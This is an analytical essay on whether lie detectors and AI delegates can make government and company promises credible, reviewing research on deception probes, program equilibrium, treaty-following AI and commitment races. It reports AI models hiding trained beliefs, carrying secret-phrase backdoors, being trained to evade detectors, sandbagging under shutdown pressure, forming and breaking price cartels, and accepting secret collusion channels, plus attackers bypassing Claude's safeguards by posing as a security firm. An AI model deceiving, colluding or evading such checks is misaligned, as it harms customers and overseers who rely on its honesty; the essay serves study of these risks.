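People are poor lie detectors, and software trained for the job does somewhat better. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 986 people each described something they really planned to do at the weekend, then invented a plan. They earned £2 if a later reader believed the invented one. The researchers trained a language model on most of the 1,536 usable statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every statement had been tested. The model classified 67% of the statements correctly, including 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths. Human readers were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

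This experiment is unusually relevant to promises because it concerns intentions. But it counted a statement as true if the writer meant it, even if, for example, rain later made them cancel the weekend hike they had planned. A perfect score would therefore have shown only that software can recognise sincerity.

General-purpose AI models have done worse. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes 12 experiments led by Michigan State University, in which more than 19,000 AI judges with assigned personas assessed recordings of people. In one experiment they recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. As a treaty monitor, such a judge would have a p of 0.86 and an f of 0.81. With L at 10, cheating would add only about 0.5 to a party's expected penalties, and honest parties would stay out. When the recordings showed people talking about friends, the judges leaned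 towards belief instead, but they were no better at spotting lies.

Giving models expert knowledge about deception did not fix this. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models the main writings behind seven theories of deception and asked them to judge whether 700 statements were truthful. Across 39,200 judgments, with and without the writings, the models were right 54.6% of the time. The share of statements they judged truthful was 32% with one theory and 88% with another, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. Two governments could therefore give the same model different theories and reach opposite verdicts on the same speech.

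Philosophy bear (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reports better results in *Lie detection and language models*. The method analysed a small model's internal activity while it processed transcripts of people talking about someone they liked or disliked, instead of asking a model for its opinion. It classified 75% of statements correctly, and when it had to pick the lie from two statements by the same speaker, it was right 87% of the time. People who watched the videos scored 52%. However, the method seems to detect how speakers feel about the person they are describing, rather than whether they are lying. It may therefore fail on an official who understates the number of a country's data centres and has no such feelings to hide.

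### Why most accusations would be wrong

In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies. Under a treaty that most parties keep, lies would be much rarer, so a larger share of the accusations would be false.

Suppose officials make 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. A detector that correctly classifies 67% of lies and 67% of truths would flag about 34 of the lies, but also about 314 of the 950 true statements, so only about 10% of its accusations would be right. At 99% accuracy, it would flag about 50 lies and 10 truths, and about 84% of its accusations would be right. At the rates von Schenk and colleagues measured, 81% for lies and 53% for truths, about 8% of its accusations would be right.

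The weaker detector would also damage the deal itself. With p at 0.67 and f at 0.33, cheating adds 0.34 × 10 = 3.4 to the expected penalties, which deters it because the gain from cheating is only 2. But an honest party would expect 4 − 3.3 − 1 = −0.3 from joining, so it would stay out. Because so many alarms would be false, other governments might act on only half of all alarms, which would cut the effective penalty to 5. Honest parties would then join, but cheating would add only 1.7 to the expected penalties, which is too little to deter it.

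### Would anyone act on the verdict?

People are reluctant to call someone a liar, and lie-detection software makes only some of them more willing to do so. In the second part of the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 2,040 readers each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. Readers without the software accused the writer 19% of the time, compared with 30% for those who were automatically given its rating. Other readers could buy the rating for five pence, and about a third tried to. When the software rated the statement a lie, 85% of those who had bought the rating made the accusation, compared with only 40% of those who had received it without asking.

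Confident accusations may even make people more resistant to an AI's verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with a verdict from an invented AI system. The verdicts were right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. The more confident the system was that an account was false, the further people moved from its verdict. This made them less accurate. People with the better system would have rated a random true account as more believable than a random false one 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone.

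Governments might show the same split. A government that wants to leave a deal can seek out an accusation and act on it, while one that values the deal can explain away even a well-founded accusation. L would then depend on what each government already wanted, and adding a human reviewer would not necessarily correct the detector's mistakes.

### How to question a machine

AI systems are in some ways easier to test than people. Inspectors can ask one the same question thousands of times, restart it from the same point, and record what it computes as it answers. These tests could help rivals learn whether an AI delegate intends to keep an agreement, and help inspectors question a laboratory's AI about work its owner has not declared.

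Some detectors use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A total above some threshold counts as a lie.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a probe, which is to pair the same true sentence once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers discard the activations from the last few words, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction and not from the truth of the finished sentence.

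Other detectors rely on questioning the model. The simplest asks whether it lied, while another asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer and looks for patterns in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, asked the model whether it had lied and read its activations as it answered, which can reveal the lie even if the model falsely says "no". They also tested a separate AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning.

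### Lies the detector has not met before

A treaty monitor could not know in advance how a model would lie, so the most informative tests use kinds of lie the detector was not trained on. Cooney and colleagues report results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and false replies by openly available models. Both probes and the method of asking a model unrelated questions performed close to chance in many settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that detectors performed worst when the conversation alone did not reveal the lie.

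One possible explanation was that researchers had trained the detectors on artificial lies that someone else had written. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead used about 200,000 examples collected from models under pressure in 12 settings. In one, a chess program played a bad move after being told that it would be shut down if it played too well. The researchers trained models to recognise some kinds of lies and tested them on the others. Performance on the unfamiliar lies still fell sharply.

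Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on models instructed to lie also work on models trained to hide something. They trained 13 such models and checked that each one acted on its hidden belief. One believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors that used probes or unrelated questions did far worse on the trained models. An AI judge that reads the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

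In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model an auditor could see. They trained probes on four models that had been instructed to lie, then tested the probes on other lies from Liars' Bench, such as a false claim of ignorance to a user who seemed dangerous. The probes did no better than guessing on some kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

| Study | Lies like those in training | Other lies | What the score measures |
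|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | 95% | 70–75% | How often a random lie looks more suspicious than a random honest reply |
| Cooney and colleagues, without the AI judge | 81–85% | 50–65% | Average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies |
| Goyal and colleagues, with the most data and access | 99% | 67% | Same as for Hopkins and colleagues |

Guessing scores 50% on both measures. The scores from Cooney and colleagues can be used directly in the small model, because the gap between p and f is double the score, minus one. Their best probe scored 65% on the trained models, which gives a gap of 0.3. That would just about deter an owner who gains 2 by cheating and risks losing 10. The unrelated questions scored 50%, which gives a gap of zero, so they would not deter any owner.

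Lie detectors often learn to recognize something that accompanies lying in their training examples, rather than lying itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are detectors that read a model's activations, by asking a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets. They compared the activations for "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Several probes tracked obedience instead of truth. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind. A new probe, trained on examples that separated truth from obedience, passed all three, so better training data may solve part of the problem.

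A detector with a high overall score can also fail where it matters most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes detectors with ranking scores of 94% and 98%. At the thresholds the researchers used, the detectors caught only 9% and 2% of the models' spontaneous lies, although these lies were subtle.

Some evidence points in the other direction. Cooney and colleagues compared 31 models and found that detectors worked better on more capable ones, at least when the models were told to lie. In the Anthropic study, asking a large model whether a conversation contained a lie gave scores of 98% to 99%, better than the specially trained detectors. But nobody had trained that model to conceal its lies, as a government might.

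A model can also mislead without lying. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false. Cooney and colleagues think it may be possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it. Such a model, much like Dobrynin, could mislead people without knowing it.

### How governments would respond to testing

If tests were nearly perfect and revealed nothing else, honest governments would have little reason to refuse them, so a refusal would be strong evidence of guilt. Suppose 20 out of 100 governments are hiding something and all 20 refuse. If only 4 of the 80 honest governments refuse, 83% of those refusing are guilty. If the test is so unreliable or intrusive that 60 honest governments refuse, the share falls to 25%, barely above the 20% of all governments that are guilty. Agreeing on the questions in advance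 would make refusal more informative, because honest governments would worry less about revealing unrelated secrets.

Some lie-detection tests do not need the speaker's consent. Software that works from transcripts can analyse any public speech, and a rich government could train it on years of a foreign leader's statements that it now knows to be true or false. A government with this advantage could use negotiations to take all the gains from peace. In the earlier territorial dispute, if only the first state had a perfect detector, it could discover the least that the second would accept and demand 0.7 of the territory. That would leave the second no better off than if it had fought, so it would do better to say nothing. If both states had the detector, neither could mislead a mediator about its minimum, and they could split the gains.

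Rulers could also use lie detection on their own officials. Several proposed ways to check AI agreements depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. In the earlier calculation, the three together caught about 66% of violations when each caught 30%. A ruler who could identify disloyal staff might stop the whistleblowers and make sure inspectors interviewed only loyal employees. That would leave only espionage, which would catch 30% of violations.

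Governments already want such tools. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that as of July 2026 the Pentagon had been preparing AI that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After critics objected that the methods lacked scientific support, the agency that vets people for American security clearances said its work to modernise the polygraph did not involve chatbots or face or voice analysis. It did not address other AI models, described in Pentagon slides, that look for deceptive patterns in language.

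Finally, a party can train to pass the test. Officials can rehearse with a copy of the software, and the owner of an AI system can adjust the system until the detector stops reacting. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to evade the paper's own detection method. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, so even their low scores may overstate how well detectors would work in a contest between states.

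Inspectors could keep the detector secret, but then the tested party could not check that it was fair. If the inspectors made a cryptographic commitment to the detector before the test and opened it afterward, the tested party could at least check that nobody had changed the detector to produce an accusation. Opening the commitment would reveal the detector, so the inspectors would need a new one for each test, different enough that training against the old one would not help.

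### Agreements that existing detectors could support

Rival states should not yet sign agreements that penalize a party when software classifies its officials' statements as lies. The best lie-detection results come from studies of volunteers describing weekend plans or people they know, and none of these studies tested coached officials defending state secrets.

A detector could be more useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose it reaches 67% accuracy on officials, and each alarm leads to an inspection that lowers the inspected party's payoff by 1. If inspections uncover 60% of real violations and never convict an innocent party, then p is 0.67 × 0.6, or about 0.4. An honest party expects 4 − 0.33 − 1, or about 2.7, from joining, while a cheat expects about 0.3. A detector that kept honest parties out when its alarms triggered penalties would therefore support the deal if they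 triggered inspections instead. However, this works only for violations that inspectors can find once they know where to look, such as an undeclared building.

Lie detectors for AI systems are closer to being useful, especially for narrow agreements between companies. Two companies might promise that their AI delegates will not pass on confidential information from a negotiation. An auditor could question each delegate about this one subject and check its records whenever the detector flagged an answer. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes worked far better when they were trained on the same kind of deception they were tested on, scoring at least 99.3% on nine of ten sets of examples. The auditor would also need proof that the model it examined was the one the company was using.

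Such audits might not require much disclosure. Goyal and colleagues found that, for familiar lies, most of the benefit of looking inside a model came from the layer nearest its output. A company might therefore be able to keep the rest of the model private, which would lower D. On some unfamiliar lies, the probes did slightly worse when they used more of the model.

Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will contribute to audits alongside other methods, but they think showing with high confidence what a model believes is far from achievable with current methods. An agreement that depended on proof that a rival's AI had no hidden goals would need that higher standard. If a promise has to outlast the leader who made it, or a shift in power, knowing what the other side intends today will not be enough, and the parties will need a way to limit what each can do later.

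## Can AI systems bind those who deploy them?

A government or company could limit its own later choices by handing a decision to an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for it. If the other side could inspect the delegate and see how it would decide, it would not have to rely on a promise. This works only if the other side can understand the delegate and the owner cannot change or bypass it. Both conditions can hold for short computer programs in a simple game, but they are much harder to meet when the delegate is a large AI model or the owner is a state.

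### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. In the version of the game in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 0.

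In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who instead submitted a program that always defects would get 0, because the code would no longer match and the other program would defect too. Since neither player can gain by switching, the two programs form a program equilibrium. An ordinary penalty comes after the cheat has profited, but here the other program's response prevents the profit.

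The comparison between the two programs' code fails if one contains an extra space, even if both programs would always make the same choices. Rivals would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and two governments that each wrote their own cooperative program would end up defecting.

Andrew Critch and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

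The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove X, and both programs' searches succeed.

Small differences in design still matter. CupodBot swaps the two actions in DupocBot's rule, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Because the programs are symmetric, any proof that one finds has a counterpart of the same length for the other, so they must make opposite choices. No program can exploit DupocBot, so CupodBot must be the one that is exploited.

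Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program could simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so each has a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's reply and copies it. The chain of simulations ends in cooperation after about 20 steps on average, and each program copies that result, so the two cooperate even if their code differs. If a player always defected, the other program would cooperate only 5% of the time, and the defector would average 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, far less than the 2 from cooperating.

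### Revealing a secret only to a party that cannot misuse it

Cooperation can also fail because the players are hiding information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in a dispute over territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the second country has hidden in one of two places.

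Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would gain the first country 1, and an attack on the wrong place would cost it 2. If it has to guess at even odds, it expects to lose 0.5, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike and gain 1. The second country therefore refuses inspections even when its army is strong. The first country, thinking the army is probably weak, makes an offer that a strong country rejects, and they go to war.

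A program could reveal the secret on condition that the other side's program accepts a peaceful split and leaves the weak point alone. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it, including peaceful outcomes that waste nothing. The result is relevant to the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that an inspecting state cannot promise to ignore what it has seen. If the inspecting state's program could not use the information, the disclosure cost D would be close to zero.

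Their first proof relies on recognising particular programs, so it has the same weakness as Tennenholtz's comparison. They then extended Oesterheld's approach to work with programs that differ. Both versions assume that a party can withhold information but cannot falsify it, so a real country would still need a way to prove how strong its army was.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the simpler example of an AI system that commits to erasing any private information it receives. They add that the same ability to commit could support extortion.

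### What happens when language models write the programs

Researchers used to write these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

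Newer models would probably do better. But the test is much easier than checking a treaty, since a strategy that betrays its partner in the eleventh round still counts as cooperative.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. The researchers told some copies to use deception. Only these copies often wrote code designed mainly to mislead the opponent, but they did not earn much more than the players they tried to deceive. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the models mostly adapted to what they had seen in earlier rounds, so a track record may have been more useful to them than access to the code.

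Outside enforcement has produced clearer gains. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in games such as a prisoner's dilemma played once. It then compared four remedies: repeated play, reputation, contracts with payments between the players, and a mediator that acts for any player who delegates to it. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when models kept changing partners.

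A mediator can publish a rule that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and neither player has to understand the other's code, but both have to trust the mediator.

A contract's wording can matter as much as its existence. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a small board on which each needed coloured chips from the other. The models could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they failed to make 32% of these payments, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for one model to 94% for another.

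In games where each AI player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time when software carried out the agreed payments automatically, compared with 61% without a contract. When the contracts were in ordinary language and another AI model interpreted them at each move, the figure was 46%. The players seemed to rely on these contracts too much and stopped making the extra trades they needed. Most models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

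In these games, the software controlled the chips and points, and no owner could take them back. The experiments are good evidence that automatic enforcement helps AI delegates cooperate, but they do not test whether a delegate can restrain its owner.

### Why a large model is harder to trust than a short program

DupocBot's rule fits in a few lines that anyone can read, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and no single weight contains a rule such as "never attack a hospital". Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs much more work before it applies to such models. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will identify features that other AI systems can reason about. The proofs of inference described earlier can show which model gave an answer, but they cannot show how that model will answer next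 time.

A rival could test the model instead. But the owner could have trained it to break the agreement when it sees a secret phrase. Ordinary tests would almost never include the phrase, so the model would look trustworthy. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, inspection leaves the equilibrium outcomes the same as in the original game. For the same reason, testing works only if a model cannot tell a test from the real situation.

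Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about behaviour. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learned about its opponent. When programs needed to be 80% confident before they cooperated, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent still left them all defecting, but removing 48% led every simulated population to cooperate. The exact threshold depends on those eight programs, but the result suggests that better inspection could achieve little until it crosses a threshold and makes a deal possible.

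Even a delegate that everyone understands binds its owner only if the owner cannot get around it. A government could replace the model after the inspection, give it false information, hand the task to a person, or retrain the model. Patell and Guest cite research showing that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Trusted hardware could show which model was running. But the delegate would also have to control something the owner could not take back, such as a deposit or a cryptographic key, so a model that only advises a general would not bind the general.

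### AI that follows treaties

States could build treaty compliance into the AI agents that work for them. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that obey their government's instructions except where this would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether its goal and planned actions were legal. Other states could then check how the agents were built, which might be less intrusive than monitoring everything the agents did.

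The proposal could also help with promises that must be kept after a power shift. A country that leads in AI might promise to share the benefits later, when the other parties would have little power to insist. Agents that had to follow the treaty could make such a promise more credible. Maas and Olasunkanmi say all of this depends on solving serious technical, legal and political problems.

In the small model, treaty-following agents would lower g, the gain from cheating. If all of a government's hacking agents refused to attack a rival's power grid, the government would have to build another agent or find people to do the work. This obstacle could grow as AI takes over more government work, because fewer officials would have the skills to do it themselves.

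Such agents can follow some rules more reliably than others. An agent can often tell whether it is entering a hospital's network. It would struggle to follow the 2015 American–Chinese pledge against stealing trade secrets to help companies, because it could not know what officials would later do with the data. Officials could also deceive an agent by telling it that a real power grid was part of a training exercise.

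*Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal problem and then decide to refuse an order.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

A government that expects AI to make it far stronger than its rivals may find it hardest to make credible promises. Patell and Guest argue that rivals of the United States would have less reason to attack first if it could credibly promise not to threaten their survival.

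A power shift makes the promise hard to make credible because penalties that look large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. Patell and Guest add a problem they call type shift, a change in the government's intentions. New leaders may take over, or the prospect of dominance may change what the current leaders want.

Suppose the rival would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from American domination. Even if the rival is certain that the current American government is sincere, it will prefer war if it sees more than a 20% chance that American intentions will change. If the chance of a change is 10% a year, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the third year.

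Spending money up front does not help. Suppose the preventive war would also cost the United States 20, and that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and later gain from domination. It can therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, so the rival learns nothing. Sunk costs work in Fearon's account because a state that is willing to fight has more reason to pay them, but here the untrustworthy government has more reason to pay.

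A penalty of at least 100 can work if it applies only when the United States breaks its promise. Both kinds of government would then hold back, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. Patell and Guest suggest three speculative ways to create such a penalty or remove the option of attacking.

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. The host could seize or destroy the chips, but Americans could still use them remotely in the meantime. A few chips would not deter an aggressive government, and Congress would be unlikely to approve sending enough abroad. The United States might also try to recapture the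 chips, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

**Automatic degradation** would use sensors to detect an American first strike and trigger the loss of important assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. After a formal complaint of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic system leaves less room for political hesitation, but a false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival might try to cause one.

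**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Both sides would also have reason to deceive the sensors, the United States to unlock its weapons and the rival to keep them locked. A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile that disables itself on entering certain airspace has to detect only its own location, not who started the war.

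Active shields are one example of what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it impossible or very difficult to attack later. Another example would be AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, or that refuse to use them that way. A rival that could verify such a guarantee would not have to guess American intentions. But models tend to gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and an AI system that helps with ordinary science may produce inventions that the armed forces can use without the system's help. The rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI systems without these limits.

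### Would the model keep to its rules?

Treaty-following AI, and any guarantee that depends on a model's refusal, can work only if developers can train a model to follow a rule in situations they did not foresee. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem, because users have often got AI systems to do things the developers wanted to prevent. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security firm.

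Developers may not know how well their training has worked. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk of catastrophic harm from its models if there had been one. A rival government would usually have less evidence than Anthropic, so it should not yet rely on a model's training alone.

How reliable a model must be depends on whether its owner wants to comply. Suppose a model refuses 99% of forbidden orders. For an honest government, this would prevent most accidental violations, which could otherwise look like cheating. A dishonest government could rephrase the order a hundred times and, if each attempt were independent, would have about a 63% chance of getting the model to obey at least once. Current training may therefore help governments that intend to keep a treaty but do little to restrain those that do not.

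Any guarantee must also carry over to each new model. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping a rule intact, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to help build a successor unless it had the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult. It would also be dangerous, because people may need to correct a model's goals, and a method for making rules permanent could preserve bad rules as easily as good ones.

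### What can bind an owner now

Companies can already use AI delegates for deals in which the stakes are mostly money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to familiar mechanisms such as escrow payments and legal contracts. For example, two companies could deposit money and let their delegates negotiate terms precise enough for software to enforce. The delegates could agree on more detailed conditions than people would have time to write, but the deposits and the courts, not the delegates, would bind the companies.

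Governments can take weaker steps. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how American AI models should behave. Congress could also demand a larger role before any first strike. A later government could reverse these measures, but if it had to do so publicly, rivals would get some warning. Secrecy would weaken this protection. For instance, current law lets a president limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress.

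Such steps may still be enough when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use that power to dominate others. The overall risk is 15%, below the 20% at which war became the better choice in the earlier example. If the rival were sure that the United States would soon have such power, the United States would have to reduce the 60% chance to 20%, and no current AI system could provide that much reassurance. The nearest available substitute is to put something valuable, such as a large stock of chips, where another government could seize it.

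## When does a stronger power to commit do harm?

Most tools that could bind a government to a promise could also bind it to a threat, and a contract that helps two rivals keep a treaty could also help two companies fix prices. So a capability can make deals easier to join or keep, which passes the earlier sorting test, and still leave people worse off.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −9.

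In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then prefers swerving, with a payoff of 1, to crashing, with a payoff of −9. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

If neither driver can commit in advance, then in one equilibrium each refuses to swerve one time in six, and both average about 2.7. If both can bind themselves, both race to do so, and each is equally likely to be first, they average 3 as long as they never clash. But with a 10% chance that both bind themselves at once, they average 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Neither gains by holding back, because a driver who waits while the other races gets 1. With these payoffs, the race leaves both worse off than if they couldn't bind themselves once the chance of a clash exceeds about 3%, but both keep racing until it reaches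 about 17%.

The chance of a clash depends on how quickly each side notices what the other has done. Suppose two governments each gain the ability to commit at a random moment in the same 30 days. Each commits immediately unless it sees that the other already has. If noticing takes a day, they clash about 6.6% of the time. If it takes three hours, they clash about 0.8% of the time, and the power to commit no longer harms them on average.

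Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 forum post *The Commitment Races problem* describes this danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect the others to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Each agent gains by committing early, even though all of them would benefit from learning more first.

Kokotajlo's main example is two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 90 computer chips, and the second can use at most 45. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two gains and gives each system 45. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 60 and the second 30. If each system has bound itself to the rule that favours it, they demand 105 chips in total,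 more than the 90 available, and fight.

One objection is that people seldom ruin themselves this way. Kokotajlo replies that people cannot make themselves resolute for life at will, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Another objection is that a clever AI system would see the disaster coming, but it might commit before it was clever enough, or its developers might build the commitment into it. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is large. Reiter's finding that governments avoid irrevocable commitments to war suggests that they, too, have been cautious so far. The race would become more likely if they came to see this caution as a disadvantage.

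### When threats become believable

Suppose a state demands a payment of 8 from its neighbour and threatens to shut down the neighbour's power grid if it refuses. An attack would cost the neighbour 10, and retaliation would cost the state 3. If the neighbour refuses to pay, the state does better to do nothing, so the neighbour can safely refuse. But if the state hands the decision to an AI delegate that will carry out the threat and that nobody can call off, the neighbour will pay 8 to avoid losing 10, and the state gains without attacking.

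The neighbour could protect itself by committing never to pay before the attacker commits, since a threat would then bring the attacker nothing but a loss of 3. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the attack goes ahead and both lose.

Extortion also depends on promises. A state that collects 8 today could demand the same again next month, which gives the neighbour a reason to refuse. If a tool let the state credibly promise to stop, the neighbour would be more willing to make the first payment. So even a tool that made only promises credible, and not threats, could help an extortionist.

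### Cartels and plots

Cartel members cannot sue each other for breaking an illegal agreement. Some cartels survive for decades, while others collapse within a few years (Blumberg, *Collusion Course*, 2022).

AI agents have shown the same weakness. In a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, three models sold drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers split 300 customers equally at $2.15, each would make a profit of $65, but a seller who took all 300 at $2.14 would make $192.

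Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in these simulations, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal, but later proposed similar schemes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These models colluded but did not reliably keep their agreements. Automatic contracts like those that helped AI agents cooperate in other experiments could have held their cartels together.

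Sellers can also keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Two agents instructed to value long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. In their theory, less data reduces the premium because the seller has trouble detecting price cuts, which makes its threat to punish them less credible. The premium was 36% with three sellers but only 3% with five. A confidential service that told every seller when a rival had cut its price could harm customers by making threats of punishment more credible.

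How a company uses a model can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents shown the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high even when the sellers offered identical goods. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only periodically, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

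Private communication makes collusion easier. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. It also warns that regulators cannot detect collusion just by reading the agents' written reasoning. In one comparison, the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

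In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret channel or secret hints in two games, and told them that this was unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused these offers but often accepted when the wording was neutral. An unwilling partner could still prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and only 3% of these alliances formed.

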